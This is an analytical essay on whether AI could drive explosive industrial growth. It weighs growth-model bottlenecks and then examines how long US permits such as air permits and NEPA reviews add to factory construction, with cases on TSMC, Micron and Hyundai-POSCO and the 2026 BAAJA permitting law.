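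In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) told Stanford alumni that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects, because the other three still limit the chain's strength. He added that growth could "indeed explode", though slowly, as machines take over the remaining links.

In these simulations, the weak links are tasks that only people can do, and production does not separately require land, ore or permits. Growth in the Jones and Tonetti model explodes once machines can do every task, which is where Binder's calculation begins. The model's results are therefore good evidence that full automation could take a long time to arrive, but weak evidence about how fast factories would multiply afterwards, because that depends on inputs the model leaves out.

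Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation evenly across all tasks, even though firms would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. A 28-fold price rise would be one such reason. Coey has not built an alternative model, and admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. The objection is strongest where invention can increase the supply of an input or replace it, as it could with a scarce alloy.

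### Cowen and the slowness of institutions

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that any standard growth model gives reliable answers about AI. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) expects AI to raise annual growth by half a percentage point, though he calls this "very much a guess". If growth started at 2 percent, the economy would then double in 28 years instead of 35. His estimate seems not to have changed much since. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a keynote in which human bottlenecks hold growth to about 2.5 percent.

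Cowen is optimistic about AI itself but expects other factors to hold it back. In an interview quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he said that the stronger AI becomes, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". He named energy, regulation, data shortages and slow institutions among those factors.

One of his arguments is cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of the economy. Much of US spending already goes to government and to subsidised services that he thinks will be slow to use AI well. Binder accepts that human services will become expensive, but he is counting machines and materials, not gross domestic product (GDP). How well AI replaces babysitters doesn't affect how fast robot-run factories multiply. Both men could be right for a while, with industrial output doubling while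 GDP grew slowly because people spent most of their money on things that had not become cheaper.

Cowen also points out that US growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year for a very long time, even as electricity and other new technologies arrived, and that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. He does not claim to be able to explain this steady growth. But none of those technologies let firms manufacture workers, so the record is a poorer guide to growth in an economy where firms could do so.

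If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how many the US Food and Drug Administration approves. The same point applies to factories, and *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* extends it to construction. Dourado, an economist, argues that land-use rules and obstacles to energy and transport projects would keep the economy stagnant, however good AI models became, until people did the political work of removing them.

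### Where Amodei, Kapoor and Narayanan differ

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe several "speed limits" between a new AI capability and its economic effects. Someone has to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and both have to deal with regulation (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *AI as Normal Technology*). A guide in their newsletter of the same name places many of the limits outside the AI systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim to know what will happen after the period they describe.

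Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, because AI able to do any job would join firms much as skilled recruits do. A robot company building its first factory from nothing also has no existing practices to change. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a related point about crime, that an attacker can skip slow organisational change. A factory owner can skip some of it too, but still needs permission to build.

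Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts many of the same limits but still expects fast progress. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he listed the speed of the outside world, including the time experiments and hardware take, and human constraints such as laws. He expected these to hold AI back at first, but thought it would later find ways around many of them. On that basis, he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

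Amodei expects e in the formula to rise as AI finds substitutes for whatever is scarce, while Cowen expects the scarce inputs to matter more and more. Kapoor and Narayanan side with Cowen on the labour market, where they think the rapid white-collar job losses Amodei predicts are unlikely.

### Physical tasks that computing cannot replace

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers cope well with things people find hard, such as mathematics, and badly with things people do without thinking, such as handling objects. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds it into a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. The amount of any task that gets done in the model is

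X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing assigned to the task, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo has AI take over every essential task in the end. Bara makes α far larger for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, and infinite for a few of them.

A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task done also does, or when one more unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. If the world's computing can never exceed some maximum, people will keep doing a bottleneck task whenever αL, the computing needed to replace them, is greater than that maximum.

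Bara's numerical example starts with 10^22 computer operations a year, growing by 22 percent annually. It assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Machines then take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. That ratio is at the top of the range Bara cites, which begins at about a hundredfold. At a hundredfold, physical work would follow cognitive work by 23 years instead of 80. The example is therefore best read as an illustration rather than a forecast.

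Bara's main result uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, so even an infinite α does not stop growth in this model. If human work has a weight of 0.1 in production and neither grows nor becomes more productive, output still grows at 0.54 a year when computing grows at 0.6. The result is mainly about wages, which keep a fixed share of income as long as people are doing something essential. A ceiling on output requires adding an elasticity of substitution below one.

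If we assume cheap, capable robots, most of Bara's physical bottlenecks disappear. The exception is a task with infinite α, which no amount of computing can complete. Bara has in mind physical limits such as energy, but a law requiring a human official to sign an approval would have the same effect.

### Moving people to the last task

When machines take over a task, the people who did it can do other work. Binder argues that if humans must still handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. For example, if 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has five. When robots take over 19 of the tasks, the 95 freed workers can join the five on the last one, giving it 20 times as many people.

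Jones and Tonetti get a much smaller number for an economy in which 5 percent of tasks can never be automated. In their formula, unlimited automation of the other tasks multiplies output by 20^(e/(1 − e)), which is 3.6 at their elasticity, e, of 0.3. Their number is smaller because they leave the freed workers out of this calculation. Moving all workers to the remaining tasks multiplies the result by 20, to about 72. Binder's own figure holds even if tasks cannot replace one another at all, so his reply is stronger than he suggests where labour is the scarce input.

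Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, which is about five years at Binder's headline rate and nearer 12 in his slower case, where people save half of output. He expects AI to have worked out the final tasks by then.

The reply assumes that displaced workers can do the last task. That would hold for work people can learn in weeks, but much less well for a craft that takes ten years to master. The reply also works only if labour is the scarce input. Freed workers can dig more ore or wind more transformers, provided someone has expanded the mines and workshops. They cannot increase the number of permits issued unless the government hires them and the law allows them to decide applications.

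### Raw materials and the record of past growth

Davidson argues from history that raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people learned to use them more efficiently, switched to others and got better at mining. For the past few hundred years, societies have also spent only a minority of their income on obtaining new materials. If materials were a hard cap, nearly all spending would go to relieving it, as the formula implies for R when e is below one. He thinks it is up to sceptics to explain why materials would limit growth now, when faster growth would bring more labour and capital for extracting them.

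A reader objected that land shortages held back growth for most of human history, and estimated that the world economy has grown tenfold four to five times in the past 10,000 years. On that record, it would be surprising to hit a resource limit during the next tenfold expansion, but not especially surprising to hit one at some point in the next thousandfold expansion. Davidson agreed that materials are harder to replace than Cobb-Douglas implies, but still expects that people can get more of them by spending more.

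His argument is more convincing about quantity than about speed. When the economy grew by a few percent a year, mining companies had decades to find new deposits and open mines. An economy that doubled every year or two would need the extra supply within months, but new mines also take time to open.

A small share of spending today is also little reassurance, because an input can look unimportant until shortly before it becomes the main constraint. Binder puts mining at about 1 percent of output and concludes that even large increases in its cost would do little harm. That is right as long as spending more money produces more ore. But in the example with e at 0.2, R's share of spending rises from 10 percent to 64 percent by the time K has doubled.

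### Inputs that money cannot buy

All of these replies are weaker when the limit is legal approval. A firm can pay for better lawyers and a better application, but it cannot lawfully buy the decision. Engineers can design around a scarce metal more easily than around a requirement to get permission. The United States industrialised before its main environmental review laws, which date from the 1970s, so its growth then does not show that approvals can expand as fast as mines did.

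Approvals do not fit the formula neatly, however. R stands for an input that the economy uses up each year to produce that year's output, such as electricity. A building permit lets a plant open and then run for decades. So if the number of approvals each year were fixed, output would still grow, but by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

Suppose a country has 100 plants of equal size and its agencies approve 20 new ones each year. The number of plants grows by 20 percent in the first year. After five years there are 200 plants and growth is 10 percent, and after 20 years there are 500 plants and growth is 4 percent. The first doubling takes five years, the second ten and the third 20. A throughput limit like this would end rapid growth within a decade or so, no matter how many robots were available to build plants.

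The input whose yearly supply grows most slowly sets the pace, and it may not be the one with the longest lead time. Drug approval, Cowen's example, is such a limit only if the regulator cannot expand along with the number of applications.

Firms could also get more out of each approval. A drug company with ten times as many good candidates would submit the best ones, so each approval would be worth more. If factory owners doubled the size of the average new plant every two years, capacity would eventually double every two years too, with the same 20 approvals. How long this could continue would depend on how large a plant one site can supply with power and water, and on whether doubling a plant's size doubles the agency's review time.

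## How much time permits add to a factory

A large US factory needs approvals from several levels of government. The table lists the ones most likely to affect its schedule, under the rules that applied before BAAJA, the US permitting law signed on 3 December 2026.

| Approval | What it covers | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Use of the land; safety of the structure, wiring and plumbing | Town, city or county |
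| Air permit | Pollutants from chimneys, vents and engines | State or local agency |
| Wastewater permit | Discharges to rivers or sewers; rain running off the site | State agency or sewer authority |
| Wetlands permit | Filling or dredging federally protected waters | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Endangered species review | Harm to listed animals and plants and their habitat | Fish and Wildlife Service |
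| NEPA review | Effects of a federal decision that the project depends on | The federal agency making that decision |

State and local officials make most of these decisions. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues under 5 percent of environmental permits, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In Arizona, for example, a state department grants permits that the federal Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act require, sometimes after comments from the EPA. Towns can cause delays too. In upstate New York, the boards of Malta and Stillwater were slow to decide on a zoning change, which held up the site where the chipmaker GlobalFoundries later built.

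Several offices can review a project at the same time. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that when Samsung applied in 2014 to expand its chip plant in Austin, Texas, the Army Corps, the state environmental commission and the city were all reviewing the project at once. Only the slowest of the three reviews could have been on the critical path.

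### New Source Review, step by step

The air permit is often the slowest of these approvals for big plants. VerWey quotes a 2017 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which called Clean Air Act permits "the primary barrier to responsible and timely facility permitting." The Act's New Source Review programme, which has six main steps, requires large new sources of pollution to get an air permit before construction.

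1. The owner works out how much of each pollutant the plant could emit in a year at full capacity. Where the air meets federal standards, a steel mill, a chemical plant or one of 26 other listed kinds of plant needs a full review if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant. For other factories, including chip plants, the threshold is 250 tons. Where the air fails a standard, the threshold is usually 100 tons for any plant, and as low as 10 in the smoggiest areas.
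2. Engineers choose the pollution controls. They list every available technology, discard those that would not work at the plant, and rank the rest by how much pollution they remove. The owner has to adopt the best one unless its cost or side effects justify a weaker choice. In areas that fail a standard, cost is no excuse, and the owner must also secure emission cuts at other plants to make up for the new pollution.
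3. Consultants model how the remaining pollution would spread. The owner has to show that the plant would not push the area over a federal limit, or use up more than a set part of the margin below it. If no suitable monitor exists nearby, this can take up to a year of measurements.
4. The agency publishes a draft permit and takes public comments for at least 30 days, with a hearing if people want one.
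5. The agency decides. Federal law gives it a year, counted from the day it judges the application complete.
6. Opponents can appeal. A permit from the EPA generally has no force until the agency's appeals board has ruled, whereas a state permit usually stays in force while a state court considers the case.

Many factory owners avoid the full process by accepting legally binding limits that keep emissions below the threshold, so they need only a simpler permit. But a plant that replaces its machines may have to go through the review again. Intel made 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes at its plant in Aloha, Oregon, under an unusually flexible permit. VerWey reports that the changes would otherwise have needed New Source Review permits, and that the flexible permit saved hundreds of business days.

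The 2017 report found that air permitting can take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. This is the slow end of the range, though people often quote it as the normal time for a chip plant. The figure also doesn't show how much of that time the agency spent on the application, how much the owner spent completing it, or whether the owner could have started building sooner.

### When NEPA applies to a private factory

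The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve or fund a project. A factory built on private land, with private money and only state permits, therefore normally needs no NEPA review. Air permits do not trigger a review either, because Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions in 1974.

NEPA usually applies to a private factory because it is on federal land, needs a federal permit, or receives federal money, such as part of the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside for chip plants. The permit is most often for filling wetlands, so an owner who finds a site without wetlands may avoid NEPA review.

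The depth of the review varies. Agencies exempt most routine decisions as a class. For others they write a short environmental assessment, and they prepare a full environmental impact statement only if they expect significant effects. Fewer than one decision in a hundred requires a full statement. Even then, under NEPA the agency must study and disclose the harm, but it can still approve the project.

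The best-known statistic on review times covers only full environmental impact statements. The White House Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 of them from 2010 to 2018 and found that they took an average of 4.5 years. The median was lower, at 3.5 years, because a minority of very slow reviews pulled the average up.

Neither number is a forecast for a factory. Most impact statements concern public works such as roads, or the management of public land. The time is counted from the agency's announcement that it will prepare a statement to its final decision, and includes delays that occur because the applicant redesigns the project or runs out of money. Projects abandoned halfway are not counted. VerWey points out that the 4.5 years exclude the time it takes to build a fab, which averages 1.86 years. Adding the two makes sense only for a plant that needs a full statement and cannot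 start construction without it.

### Comparing chip plants across countries

If permits were the main reason for slow construction, plants should go up much faster where approval is easier. Chip plants are a good test because their equipment is similar everywhere. The most widely quoted comparison comes from the engineering company Exyte, and Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown in months.

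| Region | Permits and design | Construction starts in month | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

An American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one. Eight of those months come before construction starts and 11 during it. If US owners broke ground as early as Taiwanese owners do but built at the usual American speed, a fab would still take 30 months. If they matched only Taiwan's construction speed, it would take 27.

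Permits probably account for less than the full eight months, because Exyte counts design and permits together. Herbert Blaschitz, the Exyte executive who presented the figures, said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western drawings contain, since the builders do the work every day and do not need the detail (Semiconductor Digest). Construction can presumably start earlier when there is less to draw.

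The 11-month gap during construction also has several possible causes. Crews work around the clock in Taiwan but not in the United States, which could explain much of the gap. Inspections, further permits during construction and Taiwan's experienced suppliers may explain some of it too. Exyte's table does not show how much each cause contributes. If shifts are the main reason, robots that worked through the night would shorten this part of the schedule.

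The figures are also less precise than they look. They come from a talk by one contractor, with no count of the projects behind them. Each total uses the low end of the range for permits and design. If the ranges reflect differences between projects, a slow fab would take 44 months in the US and 26 in Taiwan.

VerWey's comparison is much better supported because it covers 635 fabs on new sites that started production between 1990 and 2020. He measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production. His averages look quite different from Exyte's construction times.

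| Region | Exyte, months of construction | VerWey, months from construction start to production |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 13 | 21 |
| Southeast Asia | 16 | 26 |
| Europe (VerWey includes the Middle East) | 24 | 23 |
| United States (VerWey: the Americas) | 24 | 24 |

Southeast Asia is second fastest in Exyte's figures but slowest in VerWey's. The figures must differ partly because VerWey's data go back to 1990 and partly because the two sources include different countries. Exyte may also stop counting earlier, when a fab is able to start production. In VerWey's data, Taiwan builds fabs less than three months faster than the Americas on average, but by the 2010s its fabs took 642 days and American ones 918, a gap of nine months.

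The American figure had risen by 253 days from 665 in the 1990s. VerWey blames permitting rules for part of the slow pace, but his measure begins when construction does, so it leaves out the zoning decision, the air permit and any NEPA review that the owner finished beforehand. Those approvals cannot have added to the figure directly. The increase must have come from slower construction, a slower start-up afterward, or both.

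Lack of practice is a plausible reason why US fabs came to take longer to build. The number of new US fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while China's rose from 14 to 95. China's average construction time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. But fabs also grew larger and more complicated over those decades, and a few slow projects can greatly change an average of only 22. Taiwan's construction times rose and then fell even though it built about the same number of fabs each decade.

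Both comparisons leave out plants that were never built. Intel's representatives said that without the flexible permit in Oregon, the company would probably have moved its investment to another state or to Ireland or Israel. If slow permitting mostly drives projects away, averages of completed fabs will understate its effect.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has built several fabs on one site in Phoenix under much the same rules, which makes the site close to a repeated experiment. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* cites a Nikkei report that the first fab took nearly five years and that the company then aimed for about two, its usual pace in Taiwan. TSMC had not confirmed that target.

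The five years that Tom's Hardware counts from groundbreaking fit better if counted from the announcement in 2020. Construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024, so building and starting up the fab took about three and a half years, which is still far longer than in Taiwan.

TSMC's explanations have varied. In July 2023 it blamed a delay on a shortage of skilled workers, although it had 12,000 people on the site each day, and talked of flying in technicians from Taiwan to train them (Fortune (2023)). In January 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, complained that "every step requires a permit." He also complained about building speed, saying that once a permit came through, the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan (South China Morning Post, *TSMC’s US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*).

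Some of the delay arose because Phoenix had never had a plant of this kind and had no rules for many parts of the work. Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* reports that TSMC spent about $35 million on specialists who worked with local officials to write some 18,000 rules. A manager at United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese contractor, expected the inspection of power lines in one small area to take a day, but it took three months because the inspectors and builders were working out the procedure as they went.

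Phoenix had to write its own rules for chip factories even though Intel has made chips in nearby Chandler since the 1980s, because Chandler is a separate city. A city has to do this only once, so it should not delay the second and third fabs in Phoenix. But a company that wants to build in a hundred new places may face the same delay in many of them.

TSMC's dates since then do not show a fall from five years to two. TSMC was building its second Arizona fab by December 2022 and planned to start production there in 2026. The start date later slipped to 2028, but in January 2026 the company moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)). On that schedule, the second fab will take at least four and a half years, longer than the first.

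Permits are unlikely to be the main reason. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the finished building was due to receive its first tools only in the fourth quarter of 2026. Customers could bring that date forward, which suggests that TSMC had been pacing the work to match demand.

The third fab is better evidence of faster building. TSMC broke ground at the end of April 2025 (Evertiq (2025)) and plans to move in equipment in September 2027, about 28 months later. Volume production is due by the end of the decade. If Wccftech's headline, *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, is accurate, the permit did determine when construction of this fab began, at least at the last moment.

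Approvals have not stopped TSMC from overlapping its projects. The fourth fab was in site preparation by July 2026, and work on the fifth began on 4 December (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

### Micron in New York

Federal review played a larger part in Micron's memory-chip project at Clay, near Syracuse. In October 2022, Micron announced plans for up to four fabs and $100 billion of investment over two decades, and expected to start construction in 2024. It broke ground on 16 January 2026, 39 months after the announcement.

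The project came under NEPA because Micron wanted CHIPS Act money and also needed a permit to fill roughly 200 acres of wetlands. Federal officials and the county's development agency combined the NEPA study with the one New York law requires. They published a draft in June 2025 and the final version that November. Protected bats roost in the site's trees in the warmer months, so crews could cut trees only from November to March. An approval in April would have delayed the project by most of another year.

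But Micron also had its own reasons to wait. Memory prices collapsed soon after the announcement, and the company lost more than $5 billion in its 2023 financial year and cut its capital spending. In 2025 it decided to start production at a second Idaho fab before its first New York fab, which it expects to begin producing in about 2030.

The missed 2024 start is the clearest sign that the review delayed Micron, which could not clear the site until the study was finished. It is much harder to judge how much earlier Micron would have built without the review. A company short of cash may be content with a slow review, and the dates alone don't show whether it was ready to build sooner.

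### Hyundai-POSCO in Louisiana

A $5.8 billion steel mill project in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, backed by the South Korean steelmakers Hyundai Steel and POSCO, is a recent heavy-industry case with unusually well-documented dates. *Groups ask Louisiana court to vacate Hyundai steel plant air permit* (2026), an AI-assisted news report from Headwaters Wire, takes most of the project's dates from a court petition.

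| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | Hyundai applies for the air permit |
| 27 May 2026 | Hyundai files an addendum to its application |
| 1 September 2026 | The state holds a public hearing |
| 15 September 2026 | Public comments close |
| 23 or 26 October 2026 | The state grants the permit |
| 20 November 2026 | Opponents ask a court to cancel it |

The air permit for the Hyundai-POSCO steel mill took ten months. According to *Hyundai-POSCO secures air permit allowing for steel mill construction to begin* (Arceneaux, 2026), the petition dates the decision to 26 October, but the documents on the state's website are dated 23 October. The permit allows 824 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than eight times the level at which a steel mill needs a full review.

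Ten months is quick to permit a plant of this size, and Louisiana had agreed to expedite the review. Hyundai changed its plans during that time, so the state did not cause the whole wait. The company applied nine months after announcing the mill in March 2025 and planned to start production in 2029, so the permit took up less than a quarter of the planned schedule.

Hyundai scheduled a groundbreaking ceremony for 4 September, seven weeks before the air permit decision. The decision still came before the main building work. An owner can generally hold a ceremony and level the ground without an air permit, but may not start building the plant itself.

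Sierra Club's *LDEQ Rushing Hyundai Steel Air Permit Process Despite Community Concerns* (2026) argues that the state went too fast and gave the public too little time to read more than 2,100 pages of documents, even after adding 13 days. In the petition of 20 November, the environmental group and a local organization, RISE St. James Louisiana, asked a state court in East Baton Rouge to cancel the permit and send the matter back to the state's environmental agency.

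The groups say the agency did not analyze environmental justice, or how the pollution would affect communities that already bear a heavy burden. They also say it put no value on environmental costs and relied on an ozone monitor that was not the nearest one. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Sierra Club, Louisiana group sue to overturn air permit* (2026), which relies on the Sierra Club's own statement to confirm the filing, notes that no court has tested these claims.

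An appeal like this can add years. In 2022, a trial court in nearby St. James Parish cancelled the air permits for a huge petrochemical complex planned by Formosa Plastics. An appeals court later reversed that ruling, and the opponents asked the state's supreme court to review the case (Earthjustice's *Louisiana Groups Push for State Supreme Court to Review*).

In January 2026 Louisiana gave Formosa a fourth extension of its deadline to start building, according to Earthjustice's *Petition for Judicial Review*. An air permit normally lapses if construction does not begin within 18 months. The lawsuits no doubt made the project harder to finance, but a company can also hold on to a permit while it waits for better market conditions. The effect of the Hyundai appeal is hard to forecast because it could end within months and change nothing, or could delay the project for longer than the whole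 review did.

### What the reviews protect

The delays have to be weighed against the benefits of the reviews. A chip plant can use millions of gallons of water a day and produce thousands of tons of hazardous waste a year. The 2017 advisory report acknowledged that companies do not always have a financial reason to limit the harm to their neighbours. If a review finds a problem in the plans, the owner can usually fix it for far less than it would cost to rebuild a working plant.

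The Louisiana case offers some evidence that permit review can reduce a factory's emissions. Hyundai agreed to power some of its equipment with electricity after the Sierra Club and local groups criticised its application. Sierra Club's *LDEQ Must Conduct Full Environmental Justice Analysis of Hyundai Steel Facility* (2026) says the changes will significantly reduce emissions. The group has an interest in taking credit for the improvement, but it opposes the permit and so has little reason to praise the new design. Nobody has published an estimate of the health benefit to weigh against the ten-month delay.

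Manufacturers object more to the permit process than to its purpose. The Commerce Department asked industry about permits in 2017 and received nearly 200 responses. CSIS reports that respondents supported protecting health and the environment but complained of duplication, poor coordination between agencies and not knowing how long a decision would take. Owners who know how long the wait will be can apply early, so making it predictable might help nearly as much as shortening it.

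Factories would still face other delays even if permits were instant. In 2025 Wei told President Trump that a shortage of skilled labour would make it very difficult to finish TSMC's next $100 billion of Arizona investment within five years. The same year he blamed traffic jams for delays to the company's expansion in southwestern Japan, while the American project was moving quickly (Fortune (2025)).

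### What happens when applications multiply

All of this evidence concerns how long one approval takes, not how many applications the agencies could handle in a year. The few signs of their capacity are not reassuring. CSIS found local officials in Malta working from a makeshift trailer in 2022 to process the permits for a single company's chip plant. In Louisiana, the hearing for one air permit lasted four and a half hours (Arceneaux 2026, *Supporters, critics sound off during marathon Hyundai air permit hearing*).

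AI could do much of the work for both applicants and governments. It could draft an application, check 2,100 pages for errors and sort the public's comments, and governments could hire more officials for the rest. The minimum comment period would still add about a month, but it wouldn't limit how many permits could be issued. Court cases are harder to speed up because they depend on a limited number of judges.

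New Source Review also sets a limit that more staff cannot remove. Each big plant uses up part of the margin between an area's air quality and the federal standard. Once the margin is gone, a new plant can open only if others cut their emissions. The first few steel mills in a district may each get a permit in ten months, while the next may be unable to get one at all. Owners can look for cleaner districts or install better controls, but a region that keeps doubling its steel output without adding pollution must halve its emissions per ton with each doubling.

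## Whether approvals can be made faster or avoided

Governments can shorten the wait for a permit by giving officials deadlines, exempting projects from review, limiting lawsuits or letting builders start before the permit arrives. BAAJA, a US permitting law, does the first three. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Federal agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so estimates of how much time the law will save are still forecasts.

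### What BAAJA changes

Four senators introduced the bill on 30 September 2026 and replaced its text in November. The November version became law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarises the September version. The Senate ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* lists the later changes.

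Since 2023, federal law has given agencies one year for a short NEPA assessment and two for a full impact statement. BAAJA adds deadlines for the steps that lead up to the review and to the permit, and applicants can ask a court to enforce them. According to the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder's October memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), if an agency misses a deadline, the senior career staff responsible must spend at least half their working week fixing the problem, and the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business. In November the senators clarified that the travel limit also covers the head of the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues wetlands permits.

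NEPA covers only "major federal actions", which already excluded projects with minimal federal funding or control. BAAJA adds more exclusions. For example, a project with money from the Department of Transportation now qualifies for an exclusion only if the federal share is below $10 million. The September bill also let agencies combine existing exemptions to cover a single project, and accept an equivalent state or tribal review in place of their own. The Democrats listed no change to either provision.

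Opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge its environmental review in court, down from six years. Only people who commented during the review can sue, and according to Bookbinder, they can sue only over issues they raised themselves. If a court finds the review inadequate, it can send it back for correction, but the project's approval stays in force in the meantime.

The new time limit will save much less than five and a half years, because builders never had to wait for the six years to run out. Bookbinder, who opposes the law, thinks 150 days is ample time to sue for anyone who followed the review, and says plaintiffs try to file quickly anyway. He considers the loss of the courts' power to cancel approvals far more serious, but concedes that courts had already grown reluctant to use it, especially after the Supreme Court told them in 2025 to defer to agencies on NEPA.

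BAAJA also changes several water rules:

- Permits to discharge waste water last ten years instead of five.
- The Army Corps' nationwide permits, which give standard approval to common types of work in wetlands and rivers, also last ten years.
- States can still block a federal permit that would break their water quality standards, but a state that refuses must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable condition would solve the problem.
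- Courts reviewing a wetlands permit under the Clean Water Act can order the Corps to fix a defect only if it presents an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment.

Under the Endangered Species Act, the Interior Department can transfer to a state its duty to advise on harm to protected species. An applicant may still choose the federal service, and the department must take the job back if the state does it badly. A state with more biologists might answer sooner, but Bookbinder expects some states to stop protecting species altogether (*The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

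The most disputed part of the law protects permits that agencies have already issued. Once a project has all the federal approvals it needs, an agency generally may not revoke, suspend or materially change them in a way that interferes with construction or normal operation. The exceptions include court orders, harm to health or the environment, and action under an applicable law or regulation. An owner can claim extra damages by proving that the agency acted in bad faith.

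### How much of this reaches an ordinary factory

A factory on private land with no federal money and no wetlands gains almost nothing directly from BAAJA, because it needed no NEPA review. BAAJA also leaves the factory's air permit requirements largely unchanged. The table of contents of the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) lists sections on power lines, geothermal wells, dams, nuclear plants and wildfire emissions, but none on New Source Review.

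| Change | Effect on an ordinary factory | Projects that gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for federal reviews | Saves time only if the plant needs a federal permit or takes federal money | Mines, pipelines and power lines |
| More NEPA exclusions | Could remove the review if the federal role is small | Upgrades to existing lines and pipes |
| Limits on lawsuits | Lowers the risk of a stoppage; does not bring the start forward | Projects that opponents often sue |
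| Longer water permits | Saves renewals, not the first application | Existing plants, pipelines |
| Limits on state water refusals | Helps if the plant fills wetlands | Pipelines and power lines, which are largely exempt |
| Protection of issued permits | Reduces risk for lenders; saves no time before construction | Wind farms, mines, pipelines |
| Planning and approval of power lines | Helps if the plant is waiting for electricity | Long-distance power lines |

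The other beneficiaries are mostly energy projects. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a guide by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the law, describes energy infrastructure as the bill's main focus. It also lists new rights for mining companies to build supporting facilities. In *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), the R Street Institute welcomes exemptions from full NEPA review for rewiring power lines and upgrading gas pipelines.

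Of the projects in the previous section, Micron's in New York would probably have gained the most. It needed to fill about 200 acres of wetlands, far above the half-acre limit of the nationwide permit for industrial buildings, so it would still have needed its own permit and a NEPA study. Enforceable deadlines might have sped up that study. But Micron would still have had to avoid cutting trees in the months when bats use them, and New York's own review law would still have applied.

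The Hyundai-POSCO steel mill would have gained little. Louisiana issued the mill's air permit under a state programme, and the opponents have gone to state court, where the 150-day limit on NEPA suits does not apply. TSMC's long wait in Phoenix over inspections and building rules was also a local matter.

The electricity provisions could therefore help factories more than the permit provisions. If a finished plant is waiting for its grid connection, each month cut from the wait lets it open a month sooner. BAAJA expands federal power to approve large transmission lines and is meant to clear the queue of power stations waiting to connect to the grid. But transmission lines take years to build even after approval, so these time savings would come late.

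### The arguments over the law

Supporters expect faster and more predictable approvals to lower energy costs. *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law united big business groups, many unions, and both the fossil fuel and renewable industries. Renewable developers particularly wanted protection for issued permits after the Trump administration obstructed their projects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged every House member to vote for the bill in its *Key Vote Letter in Support of H.R. 2347* (2026).

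Critics liked the provisions on power lines but thought the package gave up too much in exchange. NRDC's *Q&A* (2026), from a large environmental group, calls the package the most significant weakening of federal environmental laws in over half a century and notes that the Senate passed it without a hearing. Clean Water Action's *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble We Don’t Need* (2026) says the water provisions do little about the delays supporters cited to justify them. That criticism fits factories fairly well, since making a permit last ten years doesn't make the first one any faster to obtain.

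The two camps also disagree about what the permit protections mean. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) warned in early November that they applied to all kinds of projects and had no exception for a later administration that concluded a permit was unlawful. Bookbinder argues that agencies would not dare use the exceptions, because they could owe billions of dollars if a court disagreed.

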